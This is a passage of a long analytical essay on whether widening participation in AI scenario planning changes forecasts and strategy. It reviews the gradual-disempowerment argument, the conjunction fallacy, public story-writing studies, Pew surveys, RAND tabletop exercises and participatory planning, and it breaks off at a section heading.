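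Kulveit and colleagues start from the reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today. People influence these systems explicitly by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy, and implicitly because the systems need human work and thought to function. For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour. Even a dictatorship that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

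AI weakens both kinds once it can do the work better or more cheaply. A union has less leverage if the employer can replace strikers with software. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to companies that don't, so the change can continue even if most managers dislike it. Voters could try to protect workers by law, but firms that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Each system then becomes less able to correct the others.

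Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and in the worst case they could go extinct.

Jedlička objects that this account has society sliding toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". That is a little unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop it. They answer "not necessarily", because pressure in one system spreads to the others. The disagreement is about when people would resist and how strongly. The data centre votes show that people can resist while they still have plenty of leverage, although electricity bills seem to have motivated them more than fear of disempowerment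 did. But if the SemiAnalysis audit is right, hundreds of local bans delayed only three projects.

A scenario can show a group losing influence only if the group has some at the beginning. *AI 2027* shows this loss for its AI researchers, who are indispensable early on but in the way by the middle of 2027. It can't show it for dockworkers, because they never affect anything in the scenario. A scenario could show their loss by including the same action twice. For example, a port union could strike in 2027 and win a raise in nine days, then strike again in 2031 and still have no reply from the company after three weeks.

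Tabletop exercises have almost the opposite problem. If workers have a seat and get one action every turn, the rules may prevent the loss of influence that the game is supposed to be about. The facilitator could give them fewer actions as automation spreads, or make their dice rolls harder. The president's seat needs the same treatment, because a player who picks from a list of options every turn will feel in charge even if AI systems write the whole list by the fourth turn.

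A scenario whose only characters are presidents and executives could still report that labour's share of national income had fallen from 60% to 20%. Readers would learn more from that figure than from a poorly written nurse character, but they still wouldn't learn when nurses could have stopped the fall, or how.

The argument also partly supports forecasts that include only a few actors. If people do lose their influence, a forecast that ignores them becomes more accurate the later the period it covers. Leaving them out would cause the most error in the early years, when a strike or an election could still change the outcome.

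### The case for a narrow cast

Forecasters have limited time and should spend most of it on the people who can change the outcome. Cairns and colleagues define power as the probability that a stakeholder can carry out its strategy in a given scenario. By that measure, the head of an AI company has more power than a dispatcher over almost every decision about AI, so an extra hour spent on the executive's options will usually improve the forecast more than an hour spent on the dispatcher's.

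Simple models also require easier judgments, which are less prone to error. Cairns and colleagues add that a rough model with known limits may be better than an elaborate one, because decision-makers who find a model too demanding may return to unaided judgment.

Detail can also mislead by making a scenario seem more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The longer story can't be more likely, because every case of it is also a case of the shorter one. Yet the average estimates (geometric means) were 0.47% for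 the longer story and 0.14% for the shorter one. Tversky and Kahneman published the result in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) and called this kind of error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion made the break in relations easier to believe by supplying a reason for it.

Adding a nurses' strike to an AI scenario could make it more convincing to readers but less likely to come true. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the last. The whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true. Adding a strike with a 30% chance, to explain why the government hesitates, lowers that to about 3%.

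This is a good argument against detail, but it applies equally to details about presidents. A paragraph on a leader's distrust of his flatterers makes a scenario more vivid and less probable, just as a paragraph on a picket line does. Leaving out the strike doesn't always avoid the problem either. If a strike has a 30% chance of stopping a release, a scenario in which the release goes smoothly assumes the 70% chance that no strike stops it. Omitting the strike has no effect on the estimate only if nothing later in the story depends on whether it happened.

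A similar worry applies to sympathy. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic gave people five dollars and invited them to donate some of it. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who saw both gave $1.43. A scenario that follows one dismissed dispatcher through her divorce might make readers care more about her than about 100,000 others who lost the same job. The effect is uncertain, since Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people and didn't find it. If it exists, it presumably already makes readers care more about the presidents and engineers whose thoughts the best-known scenario describes. Printing everybody's losses in a table beside the story would be a better remedy than removing the dispatcher.

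Leaving people out is therefore easiest to justify in a forecast over a short period in which a few people actually make the decisions, or when one option is far ahead of the others. It is harder to justify in a recommendation, where the losses of powerless people count too, or when the options are close. In the railway example, a difference of slightly more than one percentage point in the dispatchers' effect on the chance of a crisis reverses the choice.

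Before they know much about a missing group, planners can work out how much it would have to change the risk to change their answer. If dispatchers would have to raise the chance of a crisis by forty percentage points, the planners can leave them out and publish that figure, so that a dispatcher who thinks it is realistic can write in and explain why.

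## Do people outside the expert circle foresee different harms?

Inviting a missing group to help with a scenario improves the forecast only if its members foresee something the usual writers would miss. A few researchers have looked into this by asking people with no special knowledge of AI to write scenarios. Such studies were a minority of the computing papers that Barnett and colleagues reviewed.

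### Readers, writers and developers

For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked 156 residents of the European Union to write a story of about 300 words, set five years ahead, in which generative AI harms the news. The participants were split equally among ordinary news consumers, content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and people working in information technology (IT). The researchers excluded 20 stories that were off topic and 17 that a chatbot had probably written, leaving 119 from 35 consumers, 41 creators and 43 IT workers. Two researchers separately read the same 30 stories and agreed on a list of harms. One of them then sorted the remaining stories, adding new harms as they came up, and the final list had ten themes.

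News consumers, creators and developers all wrote about lost jobs, fake news, legal problems, social division and people's poor understanding of the media. They also tended to write about what was closest to them. News consumers wrote the most about well-being, including addiction and the mental harm that faked images can do, and about no longer knowing which news to trust. Creators had the most varied complaints about the quality of journalism. Hacking came up rarely, and mostly from developers, who also proposed by far the most technical fixes.

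The groups also differed a little on policy. Kieslich and colleagues asked everyone whether a legal duty to disclose the use of AI would have changed their story. Eleven creators (29%) thought it would have had no effect, compared with seven developers (18%) and five consumers (15%). With so few people, the difference could easily be chance.

We can't tell whether the differences between groups came from the writers or from their characters, because the instructions told consumers to make their main character a news consumer, creators to write about a creator, and developers to write about a developer. Kieslich and colleagues added this rule because people in a pilot study had trouble imagining unfamiliar characters, and it probably improved the stories. But a developer who had to write about a reader might have described just as much addiction and mental harm. If so, a scenario team could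 get some of the benefit of a wider group of writers just by changing its viewpoint character.

The instructions may also have suggested some of the harms in the stories. Before writing, everyone read a short description of generative AI that mentioned problems with accuracy, attribution and bias. Nearly every story dealt with the quality of the media, and worries about inaccuracy were especially common. Many of the writers would no doubt have thought of inaccuracy anyway, but *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) gives some reason to think that prompts matter. In that experiment, 40 people in 11 teams brainstormed the risks of AI chatbots, and the risks they saw at the start affected which ones they named later.

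### What the expert lists lacked

Kieslich and colleagues compared their ten themes with published lists of AI risks, which researchers had mostly compiled from earlier literature or expert workshops. Much of the content overlapped, including misinformation, deliberate misuse and security. Kieslich and colleagues thought the stories added the economic position of people who work in the news and the moral compromises that follow from it. In one story, a journalist knows that the AI may be unreliable and has to choose between using it for his article and doing the slower research himself.

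One of the cited expert lists already has a category for labour and creativity, so job loss was not new in itself. The new part is an account of how one harm leads to another. A list with separate entries for "job loss" and "misinformation" leaves out the honest reporter who might publish errors because he fears being slower than his competitors. A regulator who expects misinformation to come from propagandists would write rules that don't cover that reporter.

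Several of the experts' lists also include the environmental harms of AI, which none of the public's 119 stories mentions. The task pointed people towards the news, which partly explains the omission, and Kieslich and colleagues conclude that the two approaches complement each other. In November 2026, American voters turned against data centres. They were different people from the story writers, on a different continent, but the stories would have given a planner in 2023 no warning that ordinary people might come to care about what AI physically requires.

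Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos ran a second study, *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), in which people could choose whether to write about something good or something bad. They collected 106 usable stories from Americans about personal chatbots and counted how many described each kind of effect. Some stories described more than one.

| | Good effects | Bad effects |
|---|---|---|
| On individuals | 47 stories | 40 stories |
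| On society | 5 stories | 26 stories |

People could easily imagine a chatbot helping someone lose weight, learn faster or feel less lonely, but hardly anyone could imagine chatbots making society better. A company that surveyed its users only about their own experience would learn about the personal benefits in the top row of this table, but not the views about society in the bottom row.

Most of the writers worried about the effects of relying on chatbots, such as lost skills, lost jobs and growing dependence on a few large companies, rather than about chatbots malfunctioning. Some asked what would be left for humans to do once nobody could tell a person's words from a machine's. Kieslich and colleagues say earlier assessments mostly passed over this question in favour of risks that are easier to measure. One writer expected people to abandon religion, and another expected isolation to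 lower the birth rate.

It is tempting to conclude that outsiders see things that experts don't. But a large group will produce a longer list than a small one even if everyone in both thinks alike. Suppose one person in a hundred would think of a particular harm. The chance that at least one of 119 writers mentions it is about 70% (1 − 0.99¹¹⁹). For a panel of 20, like the one that advised the Centre for Future Generations, it is about 18%. To show that the outsiders' knowledge made the difference, the researchers would have needed a similar number of AI experts to write stories to the same instructions, and neither study had such a group. (The developers in the news study worked in information technology, which is not the same as studying the risks of AI.)

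### Do the people most at risk foresee the most harm?

In the chatbot study, 59% of White writers described harmful effects, compared with 44% of everyone else. This was the only statistically significant link between a writer's background and the story. Kieslich and colleagues had not expected it, because other research has found that AI tools can discriminate against people of colour. People who had experienced discrimination at least sometimes seemed less hopeful, with 39% describing benefits compared with 51% of the rest, but that difference was not significant. The sample was too small to settle either question, but the results suggest that a scenario team shouldn't invite a member of a group assuming it already knows what that person will say.

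Even AI researchers may see different harms depending on where they live. *A Qualitative Study on Cultural Hegemony and the Impacts of AI* (Brown, Larasati and colleagues, AAAI/ACM conference on AI ethics, 2024) reviews interviews and similar studies with people who build or research AI. It separates concerns about the tool, such as biased data or unexplainable results, from concerns about its effects on society. In rich countries, many practitioners treated the social effects as a matter of personal or professional preference. In one set of interviews, 21 Australian practitioners cared more about obeying existing law than about wider ethical effects.

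According to Brown and colleagues, researchers in low- and middle-income countries took a broader view of what counts as an impact. They included the damage global companies do, the undue influence of wealthy nations, and "philanthrocapitalism", in which rich donors run charity like a business. They also objected that affected communities have no part in discussions of AI's impact.

The evidence for this contrast is thin. The main search found 27 papers, nearly all about practitioners in rich countries or large technology companies. A second search, specifically for researchers in under-represented countries, added only four. With so few studies, the contrast could partly reflect which questions the interviewers asked. Brown and colleagues reasonably treat the shortage as a finding, but it also limits what anyone can say about the views of researchers left out of these studies.

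Experts in rich countries also consider power. One of the expert lists in the news study includes "concentration of authority". The disagreement may be more about timing. *AI 2027* presents the concentration of power as a harm that could occur in 2027 or 2028, but a researcher whose country already depends on foreign companies for its AI may think it has already occurred. A scenario that starts before anyone has lost power would look inaccurate to her.

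Large expert surveys include few researchers from Africa or from Latin America and the Caribbean. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a multi-round survey of 272 AI risk experts. Of the 211 whose region it lists, 167 were in North America or Europe, 3 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 2 in Africa.

Some researchers have gone further and worked with people who are neither experts nor well off. Oluwatuyi, Pillay and colleagues (2026), in *Collectively Reimagining Artificial Intelligence With Marginalized Communities*, held three day-long workshops in Ocean View, a poor township in Cape Town that the apartheid government created in 1968 for people it had forced out of their homes nearby. Local artists opened each workshop with their impressions of AI, including a robotic dance and a painting. The participants tried chatbots and an automated system for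 growing plants without soil, and in the last session they designed AI tools for the community. One group wanted a bot to guide people to useful services, and the other wanted a voice assistant that understood Afrikaaps, the local dialect. An artist had already made a chatbot that answered in Afrikaaps, and people tested it by asking when the next pension payment was due and how to get from the police station to the clinic.

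The organisers had asked how AI could help with the problems people face in Ocean View, so the workshops mostly produced wishes. Attendance also fell from 24 to 18 to 12, and people who liked the idea of AI may have been more likely to come back. Even so, a wish can point to a harm. If a pension office replaced its counter staff with a chatbot that didn't understand Afrikaaps, some residents would find it harder to get their money, even if nobody misused the system and it worked perfectly by its owner's standards.

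### Who people think should act

Outsiders might agree with experts about the harms but have different ideas about what to do. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, using stories by the language model GPT-4 from *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), an earlier paper by three of the four researchers. The prompt asked for stories of about 300 words set in the United States in 2029, with characters who have motives and a harm that remains unresolved. The researchers chose ten harms in advance, including unemployment, addiction and misinformation, so the study can't reveal a harm that experts had missed.

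Forty Americans each read stories about three of the harms. For each story, they named four people or organisations that could prevent the harm and said what each should do. After merging duplicates and removing proposals that no policy could carry out, the researchers had 228 pairs of actor and action, covering 12 kinds of actor and 41 kinds of action. The government appeared in 27% of the pairs, technology companies in 26%, news publishers in 21% and schools in 9%. Unions came up only in answers about unemployment, including one proposal that they force employers to handle AI-related layoffs fairly.

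Barnett and colleagues point out that these answers spread responsibility more widely than the EU's AI Act, which mostly gives duties to the companies that develop AI systems and the organisations that use them. They also note that people wanted schools to teach the harms of AI, while governments have put more money into technical skills. The comparison is informal, since they didn't check each of the 228 pairs against the law. Schools and unions might also be missing from the AI Act because other laws deal with education and employment. The answers may be more useful to scenario writers than to lawyers, because a few people with no training in AI policy mentioned unions, which somebody writing about mass layoffs could easily forget.

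A second survey asked 86 other people to rate the proposals. They liked most of them, with an average agreement of 5.65 out of 7, but their priorities differed from the first group's most frequent suggestions. The government's share fell to 10% among the five highest-priority proposals for each harm. Bans and strict limits on AI did badly, and "Employers should not replace human jobs with AI" divided people sharply. Only one person had suggested that companies should need users' consent before training personalised AI on them, but this was among the most popular ideas for keeping people in control.

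The proposals that the researchers removed are worth reconsidering. One was that families and friends should step in when somebody becomes addicted to AI-generated content. Policymakers can't order families to do this, so it makes sense to leave it out of a briefing for them, but a forecaster would want to keep it because what families do affects how much damage the addiction causes.

### How far apart are experts and the public?

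The largest of these comparisons uses a survey rather than stories. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports what 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts told the Pew Research Center in 2024. The experts lived in the United States and had written or presented work at one of 21 AI conferences.

| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
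| Expect AI to be good for the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Expect AI to mean fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Expect fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
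| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | About 60% | 56% |

The public and experts are about equally worried about bias and inaccurate information. The public is much more worried about jobs and human connection, which fits the stories about chatbots. But Pew supplied the list of harms, so the survey measures how seriously people take each one, not whether they would have thought of it themselves.

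Although the experts were less pessimistic than the public about jobs overall, they were almost twice as likely to expect job losses for truck drivers. The experts may have known more about self-driving vehicles, or the public may have known more about what drivers do besides driving. A scenario writer who wanted to warn drivers would have done better to ask the experts, but one who wanted to know whether drivers were about to organise against AI would have needed the public's answer, even if it turned out to be wrong.

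Part of the gap may reflect differences in how AI will affect each group, rather than a disagreement about facts. When Pew asked people whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, 76% of the experts expected to benefit, compared with 24% of the public. Both groups could be right, since a conference speaker on machine learning and a cashier can reasonably expect different things from the same technology. But either group could misjudge how AI will affect others if it generalizes from its own prospects.

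The experts also disagreed among themselves. Among the men, 63% expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of the women. This 27-point gap is more than two-thirds as wide as the one between experts and the public. University experts also had much less trust in companies to develop AI responsibly than experts in business did. So an organiser who could invite only experts could still get quite different opinions by choosing different experts. McClain and colleagues received too few replies from Black or Hispanic experts to report their views separately.

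Public attitudes have barely changed since then. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% were more excited than concerned, compared with 51% and 11% in 2024.

### Has anybody checked who was right?

None of the story-writing studies, workshops or opinion surveys above scored participants' expectations against what happened later. Kieslich and colleagues asked for believable, plausible stories, not predictions. A fair score would have to count false alarms, because a person who names fifty harms will be right about more of them than a person who names five, but also wrong about more.

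Some of the stories could be compared with real events fairly soon, since the news study asked its writers in 2023 to imagine 2028. In one, an illustrator recognises his own drawing in something an AI has produced without his permission, and anybody could check whether that has happened. It would be much harder to decide whether society had become "polarised", or whether AI was the cause.

The nearest thing to a test is a forecasting tournament that ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both substantially outperformed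 a comparison group of educated members of the public. Both also underestimated how fast AI would progress.

This is evidence against relying on the public for probabilities. It is weaker evidence on whether the public can spot a harm, because the organisers had already written the questions. The questions with known answers covered subjects such as bioweapons, carbon capture and AI benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Most people have no first-hand knowledge of these subjects. An insurance clerk would probably do badly on a question about carbon capture, but might do well on one about how soon her employer will let a chatbot refuse a claim.

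The tie between experts and superforecasters suggests that knowing a field well is not the only way to judge what will happen in it, since superforecasters are chosen only for their forecasting record. A team could therefore ask affected people what might go wrong and ask good forecasters how likely it is. This would use each group for what it seems to do best, though none of these studies tried the combination.

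The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public give probabilities for questions about AI. The results may provide better evidence, since researchers should eventually be able to compare the groups' accuracy on AI specifically. But the comparison will cover only the harms that someone thought to include in the questions.

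## Does changing who takes part change the strategy?

People can fear different things about AI and still want the same policy. A finance minister who worries about tax receipts and a union that worries about its members might both ask for better unemployment insurance. So a wider group may foresee more harms without choosing a different strategy. Most of the evidence on this comes from workshops and games with other purposes, and their organisers usually changed several things at once.

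### Training for jobs that may not exist

In July 2026, two nonprofits, the Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust, invited 46 people to Washington for two days to plan for 2030. The Partnership on AI brings AI companies together with civil society groups, and the Windfall Trust works on the economic effects of AI. According to the Partnership's *Planning for More Than One Future*, about a third of the participants came from industry, including the leading AI labs. The rest came from trade unions and civil society organisations, plus several from multilateral and development institutions.

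Partnership on AI's *Steering AI’s Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* describes the two scenarios participants worked with. In the slow one, AI improves at a decreasing pace and mainly affects knowledge work. More people are underemployed, on short contracts or living on unpredictable incomes, but headline unemployment never gets bad enough to make governments act. In the fast one, AI and robotics advance quickly, jobs disappear faster than new ones appear, and the gains go mainly to people who own assets. The organisers wanted participants to find actions worth starting in 2026 whichever future arrived, and didn't offer either scenario as a prediction.

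One track discussed the United States and the other global effects. Small groups in each track edited a list of draft recommendations, added their own and voted for the most promising. The American track leaned towards taxing wealth from AI, wider collective bargaining, more generous unemployment insurance, and public services that don't depend on having a job. The global track favoured open-source models trained on local data, worker protections in public procurement, a say for workers in how employers use AI, and better data on how AI affects jobs.

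American participants generally prioritized training in both scenarios. Global participants were more likely to see it as useful mainly in the slow scenario, and in the fast one they leaned towards public investment and social protection.

Simple arithmetic supports the global participants. Suppose AI eliminates 100,000 jobs in a region and creates 40,000. Even if training prepares everyone perfectly for the new jobs, 60,000 people still have no work. The Americans could reply that some of the 40,000 jobs would stay empty without training, and that community colleges and apprenticeships already exist and could expand quickly. The Americans also wanted social protection, so the two tracks mostly disagreed about how much weight to give training. That disagreement still matters because money a government spends on training can't also be spent on benefits.

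The two tracks used the same scenarios but answered different questions, so the difference in their recommendations may not be due to who took part. One person could consistently recommend training for Ohio, which has plenty of community colleges, and cash payments for a country that has few. The organisers could have separated the two explanations in an extra hour by asking each track to vote on the other's question. If the global participants had also doubted the value of training in Ohio, the difference would have come from who was voting rather than which place they were voting on.

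The draft list makes it harder to tell how the choice of participants affected the result. It covered taxation, public investment and worker power before the workshop began, so the support for collective bargaining doesn't show that union members introduced an idea others would have missed. The organisers had also discussed their ideas with a steering committee in the spring, and its members may have influenced the result more than most participants did. The items participants crossed out or added would be a better measure of their influence.

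Local knowledge probably did affect one part of the discussion, which was how to pay for new measures. The global track was especially wary of loans because many countries already have heavy debts. An American planner could easily propose an international loan fund without seeing that problem.

In the American track, some participants opposed the government taking ownership stakes in leading AI companies. In the global track, the strongest objection was to pausing AI agents already in use while somebody reviewed their effects. It matters whether these objections came from AI companies, unions or both, but the workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. The rule probably made people more candid. Vote totals for each type of organisation would show which groups objected without naming anyone.

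A mixed group also didn't guarantee a strategy its members thought was adequate. Many participants were uneasy that their proposals might be too small for the fast future. Some wanted certain warning signs to trigger an expansion of unemployment insurance without waiting for a political decision, while others said governments have only ever built such policies after a crisis.

### RAND changes the crisis along with the players

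RAND has also run exercises beyond the National Security Council, with players taking the roles of business and civil society leaders dealing with problems caused by AI. It described these exercises in *Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario*, published in April 2026. *Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) later combined findings from this scenario and another, "Economic Crisis". It covers 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026, with players from government, business and civil society.

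In nearly every one of those games, players warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to do most of the intellectual work people do, could quickly displace whole categories of workers and overwhelm the safety net. Players in RAND's games for officials and security analysts had other priorities. In "Robot Insurgency", the scenario about rogue AI agents, Smith and colleagues found that players mainly wanted to know who was responsible. In "Viral Uplift", an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* that players put earlier warning of disease first.

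| Scenario | Games | Players | What they stressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Officials and analysts | Identifying the attacker, rapid analysis, tougher infrastructure, a plan made in advance |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Officials, analysts and subject experts (119 in all) | Biological surveillance and early warning |
| Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | 26 | People from government, business and civil society | Job losses too fast for the safety net |

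The scenario, the roles and the players all changed together, so the table can't show which of them led officials to focus on attackers and everyone else to focus on workers. The scenario alone might explain the focus on workers, since almost anybody would talk about jobs in a game about an economic crisis.

The first two rows suggest that strategy depends heavily on the crisis itself. Both sets of games relied on officials, analysts and experts, yet one set of players concentrated on tracing a cyberattack and the other on detecting a virus. Even within "Robot Insurgency", players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so learning who was responsible could change the strategy even if the participants stayed the same.

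Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the same people changed their focus during an exercise. Participants responded to a scenario in which AI could replace every job by 2030. They arrived thinking about familiar programmes, such as unemployment insurance, a universal basic income and retraining, and left asking what human participation in the economy is for. This is the organisers' impression, and the conversation may have changed people's thinking as much as the scenario did.

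A participant's role and background can also have separate effects. A retired general playing a union leader may well threaten a strike, in which case organisers could get much of the benefit just by adding a union role. But he may also give in as soon as the president appeals to the national interest, in which case they would need someone who has been through a strike.

### What companies, insurers and unions could do

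Adding participants also makes new actions possible, because there are some the government cannot take itself. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on earlier research, interviews and five RAND tabletop exercises to identify how organisations outside government could reduce the risks of advanced AI under existing laws and market conditions.

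They divide the work into three roles. Companies that develop or use AI would manage the technical risks. A frontier developer could document the case that its system is safe, while a small firm could start by listing where it uses AI, naming an executive who is responsible and making sure a person can override the system when it matters. Large buyers, investors and insurers would create incentives by making safety a condition of doing business. Employers, charities, unions, professional bodies and community groups would prepare people for job losses and give them credible information.

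Some of these options would be hard to find in a game where everyone plays a cabinet member. In "Robot Insurgency", officials discussed fitting shutdown switches to many products. An insurer could refuse to cover warehouse robots that lack a switch, and could do so years before any attack and without a new law. Officials could think of this and ask insurers to do it, but a player representing an insurer would also have to decide whether the company could afford to lose the customers.

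The RAND study doesn't show that different players produced these ideas, though. Cibralic and colleagues were looking for useful things that organisations outside government could do, and the games were only one of their sources. That aim may also have affected the role they give unions, whose listed tasks all support stability and trust. At the Washington workshop, which included union members, participants backed wider collective bargaining. A union with more bargaining power might help retrain people, but it might also delay automation or make it more expensive. A planner who sees unions mainly as a source of stability could miss those effects on automation.

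### Who comes, and who speaks

Researchers in environmental planning have much more experience of bringing stakeholders into scenario work. In *Stakeholder inclusion in scenario planning*, Andersen, Hansen and Selin (2021) reviewed European projects on subjects such as forests, rivers, transport and energy. They started with 198 articles from 2003 to 2016 and kept the 30 that described the stakeholders, what they did and how they took part. This selection probably favours projects that took participation seriously.

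Even so, only five of the 30 explicitly reported including citizens. The most common participants were professionals representing organisations. Farmers, forest owners and others with a personal stake also took part. Some of the people counted as citizens were local leaders. A Swiss project relied mainly on teachers and pastors to represent the general public, and a Portuguese one invited teachers, leaders of environmental and women's groups, and presidents of student associations.

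If planners include stakeholders for their knowledge, the timing matters. Projects usually interviewed people before the first workshop, so interviewees could supply facts but had little say in how the researchers used those facts. A Swedish forestry project gave its interviewees more influence by asking them to rank the factors that mattered most for managing the forest. The Centre for Future Generations dropped public backlash from its AI scenarios at a similar step.

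Most projects were vague about how they chose people. Some asked their first participants to suggest others, as RAND did for some of its games. In the most careful method Andersen and colleagues found, organisers first define categories of people who affect the subject or are affected by it, then set a minimum number for each category. They look for individuals only after that, which makes it harder to start with friends and colleagues.

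People who are invited may not come. The Swedish project invited 70 people to a workshop, and 14 took part. Many of the intended participants ran small businesses, and the project didn't pay them for their time. Another project held three workshops, which drew 57, 9 and 20 people. An AI company can send an employee to Washington for two days on full pay, but a self-employed translator would lose two days' income by going.

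People who attend a workshop may still say little. In a Slovak project about forests in a national park, about 95% of the minority participants had only a primary education, and bad experiences at earlier public meetings discouraged them from taking a full part in the workshop. One of their representatives said that "they won't take our comments seriously anyway". But only two of the 40 people the project invited to give interviews refused. If a care worker joins a wargame with generals and the strategy stays the same, she may have agreed with them or decided that it wasn't worth speaking.

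### Effects after the first year

*Participatory scenario planning in place-based social-ecological research* (Oteros-Rozas, Martín-López and colleagues, 2015) compares 23 projects in 17 countries in which researchers and local people built scenarios for places such as the French Alps, a fishing site near Mombasa and the Torres Strait Islands. Oteros-Rozas and colleagues conclude that the projects built common understanding and helped people learn about planning, but they call for more systematic monitoring of whether participation leads to collective action. Cairns and Wright, citing an appendix to the study, report that only two of the 23 projects had evidence of effects more than a year after completion.

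That is a low number, especially since the researchers were reporting on their own projects and had good reason to mention any lasting success. Five of the projects ended only in 2014, a year before the study came out, so they had little time to show lasting effects. Without those five, the figure is still at best two in 18. Some effects may also have gone unrecorded because nobody checked later. Cairns and Wright think a proper answer would require reviewing many projects at least ten years after they ended.

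A project can also change a strategy and still have no lasting effect. Cairns and Wright warn that powerful outsiders may block a local plan, sometimes while supporting it in public. In 14 of these 23 cases, Oteros-Rozas and colleagues list large industries such as mining, fishing or palm oil as key actors, even where they had no formal part in governing the area. In two Colombian cases, criminal and guerrilla groups counted as part of the governance system. If a workshop leads villagers to agree on a plan to protect a forest and a palm oil company clears it anyway, the workshop has changed the plan without saving the forest. Data workers could likewise produce a sensible plan for delaying a risky AI model, but nobody at the company would have to read it.

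The figure of two in 23 measures what happened to the plans later, so it can't show whether different participants would write a different plan. It also has no comparison group, because none of these places was matched with a similar one where officials did the planning alone.

### One crisis, with casts chosen by lot

A mixed group of players isn't enough for a comparison either. In July 2019, more than 100 leaders from business, government and universities took part in Defend Forward, a game about cyberattacks at the US Naval War College. According to ACC Docket's *How Cyber Wargames Help Businesses and the US Government Protect National Security*, Jacquelyn Schneider, who led the design team, wanted to see how government and private-sector response strategies would interact and where friction would arise. A game like this might reveal that a bank plans to disconnect a system the government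 is counting on. But to find out whether the bank's presence changes the government's decision, somebody also has to run the game without the bank.

A fair test would use one scenario and choose players at random from a pool of volunteers, half of them officials and analysts and half people such as nurses, union representatives and small employers. It would need four kinds of game, because the roles in the game and the players' backgrounds can have separate effects.

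| | Cabinet seats only | Cabinet seats plus hospitals, workers and residents |
|---|---|---|
| Officials and analysts play | A | B |
| Both halves of the pool play | C | D |

Every game would have twelve players, the same briefing and the same time limit. Comparing the columns would show the effect of extra seats, and comparing the rows the effect of different players. If B differs from A but C doesn't, organisers can add seats and keep inviting the people they already know. If the rows differ, organisers need to recruit more widely.

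Each game counts as one result, because twelve people who have argued for two hours don't reach independent conclusions. By a standard formula, each side of a comparison needs about 16/d² games for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the conventional 5% threshold. Here d is the size of the effect divided by the standard deviation between games with the same cast. Detecting a large effect (d = 1) takes 16 games a side, or 32 in total, with eight of each kind and 384 players. Detecting an effect half that size takes 64 a side, or 128 in total. RAND's published reports already cover 46 games (four of "Robot Insurgency", six about a Chinese AI programme, ten of "Viral Uplift" and the 26 economic and civil society games), so testing for a large effect is feasible.

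At the end of each game, the players would write down their strategy on a standard form, and an editor would delete remarks that reveal who they are. Judges who don't know the cast could then record what each plan does, such as whether it exempts hospitals from a shutdown, and separately score how good it is. The records would show whether the cast changes the strategy. Scoring the plans is harder, because judges' own backgrounds may affect what they value. Security experts may favour a plan that identifies the attacker quickly, and nurses one that keeps ventilators running. The panel should therefore include both, and the organisers should publish each group's scores separately. They should also ask the judges to guess which cast wrote each plan. If the guesses are much better than chance, the scores may partly reflect what the judges think of the players.

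The organisers could rely less on the judges' opinions by basing some games on a real crisis with the names changed. Judges could then compare each plan with the problems that occurred and count how many it had prepared for. These games would be less informative about AI far more capable than today's. They would also work only if the players didn't recognise the crisis, so a water shortage in a foreign city in the 1970s would be safer than a recent pandemic.

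## What happened in other fields when affected groups were missing from the planning?

In July 2004, more than 300 officials met in Louisiana to plan for an imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam, that floods New Orleans. Thirteen months later Hurricane Katrina flooded the city, so we can compare the exercise with the kind of disaster it planned for. In two older debates, over computer models of the world economy and over climate policy, researchers from poorer countries re-examined analysis that richer countries had dominated and reached different conclusions.

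### People without cars

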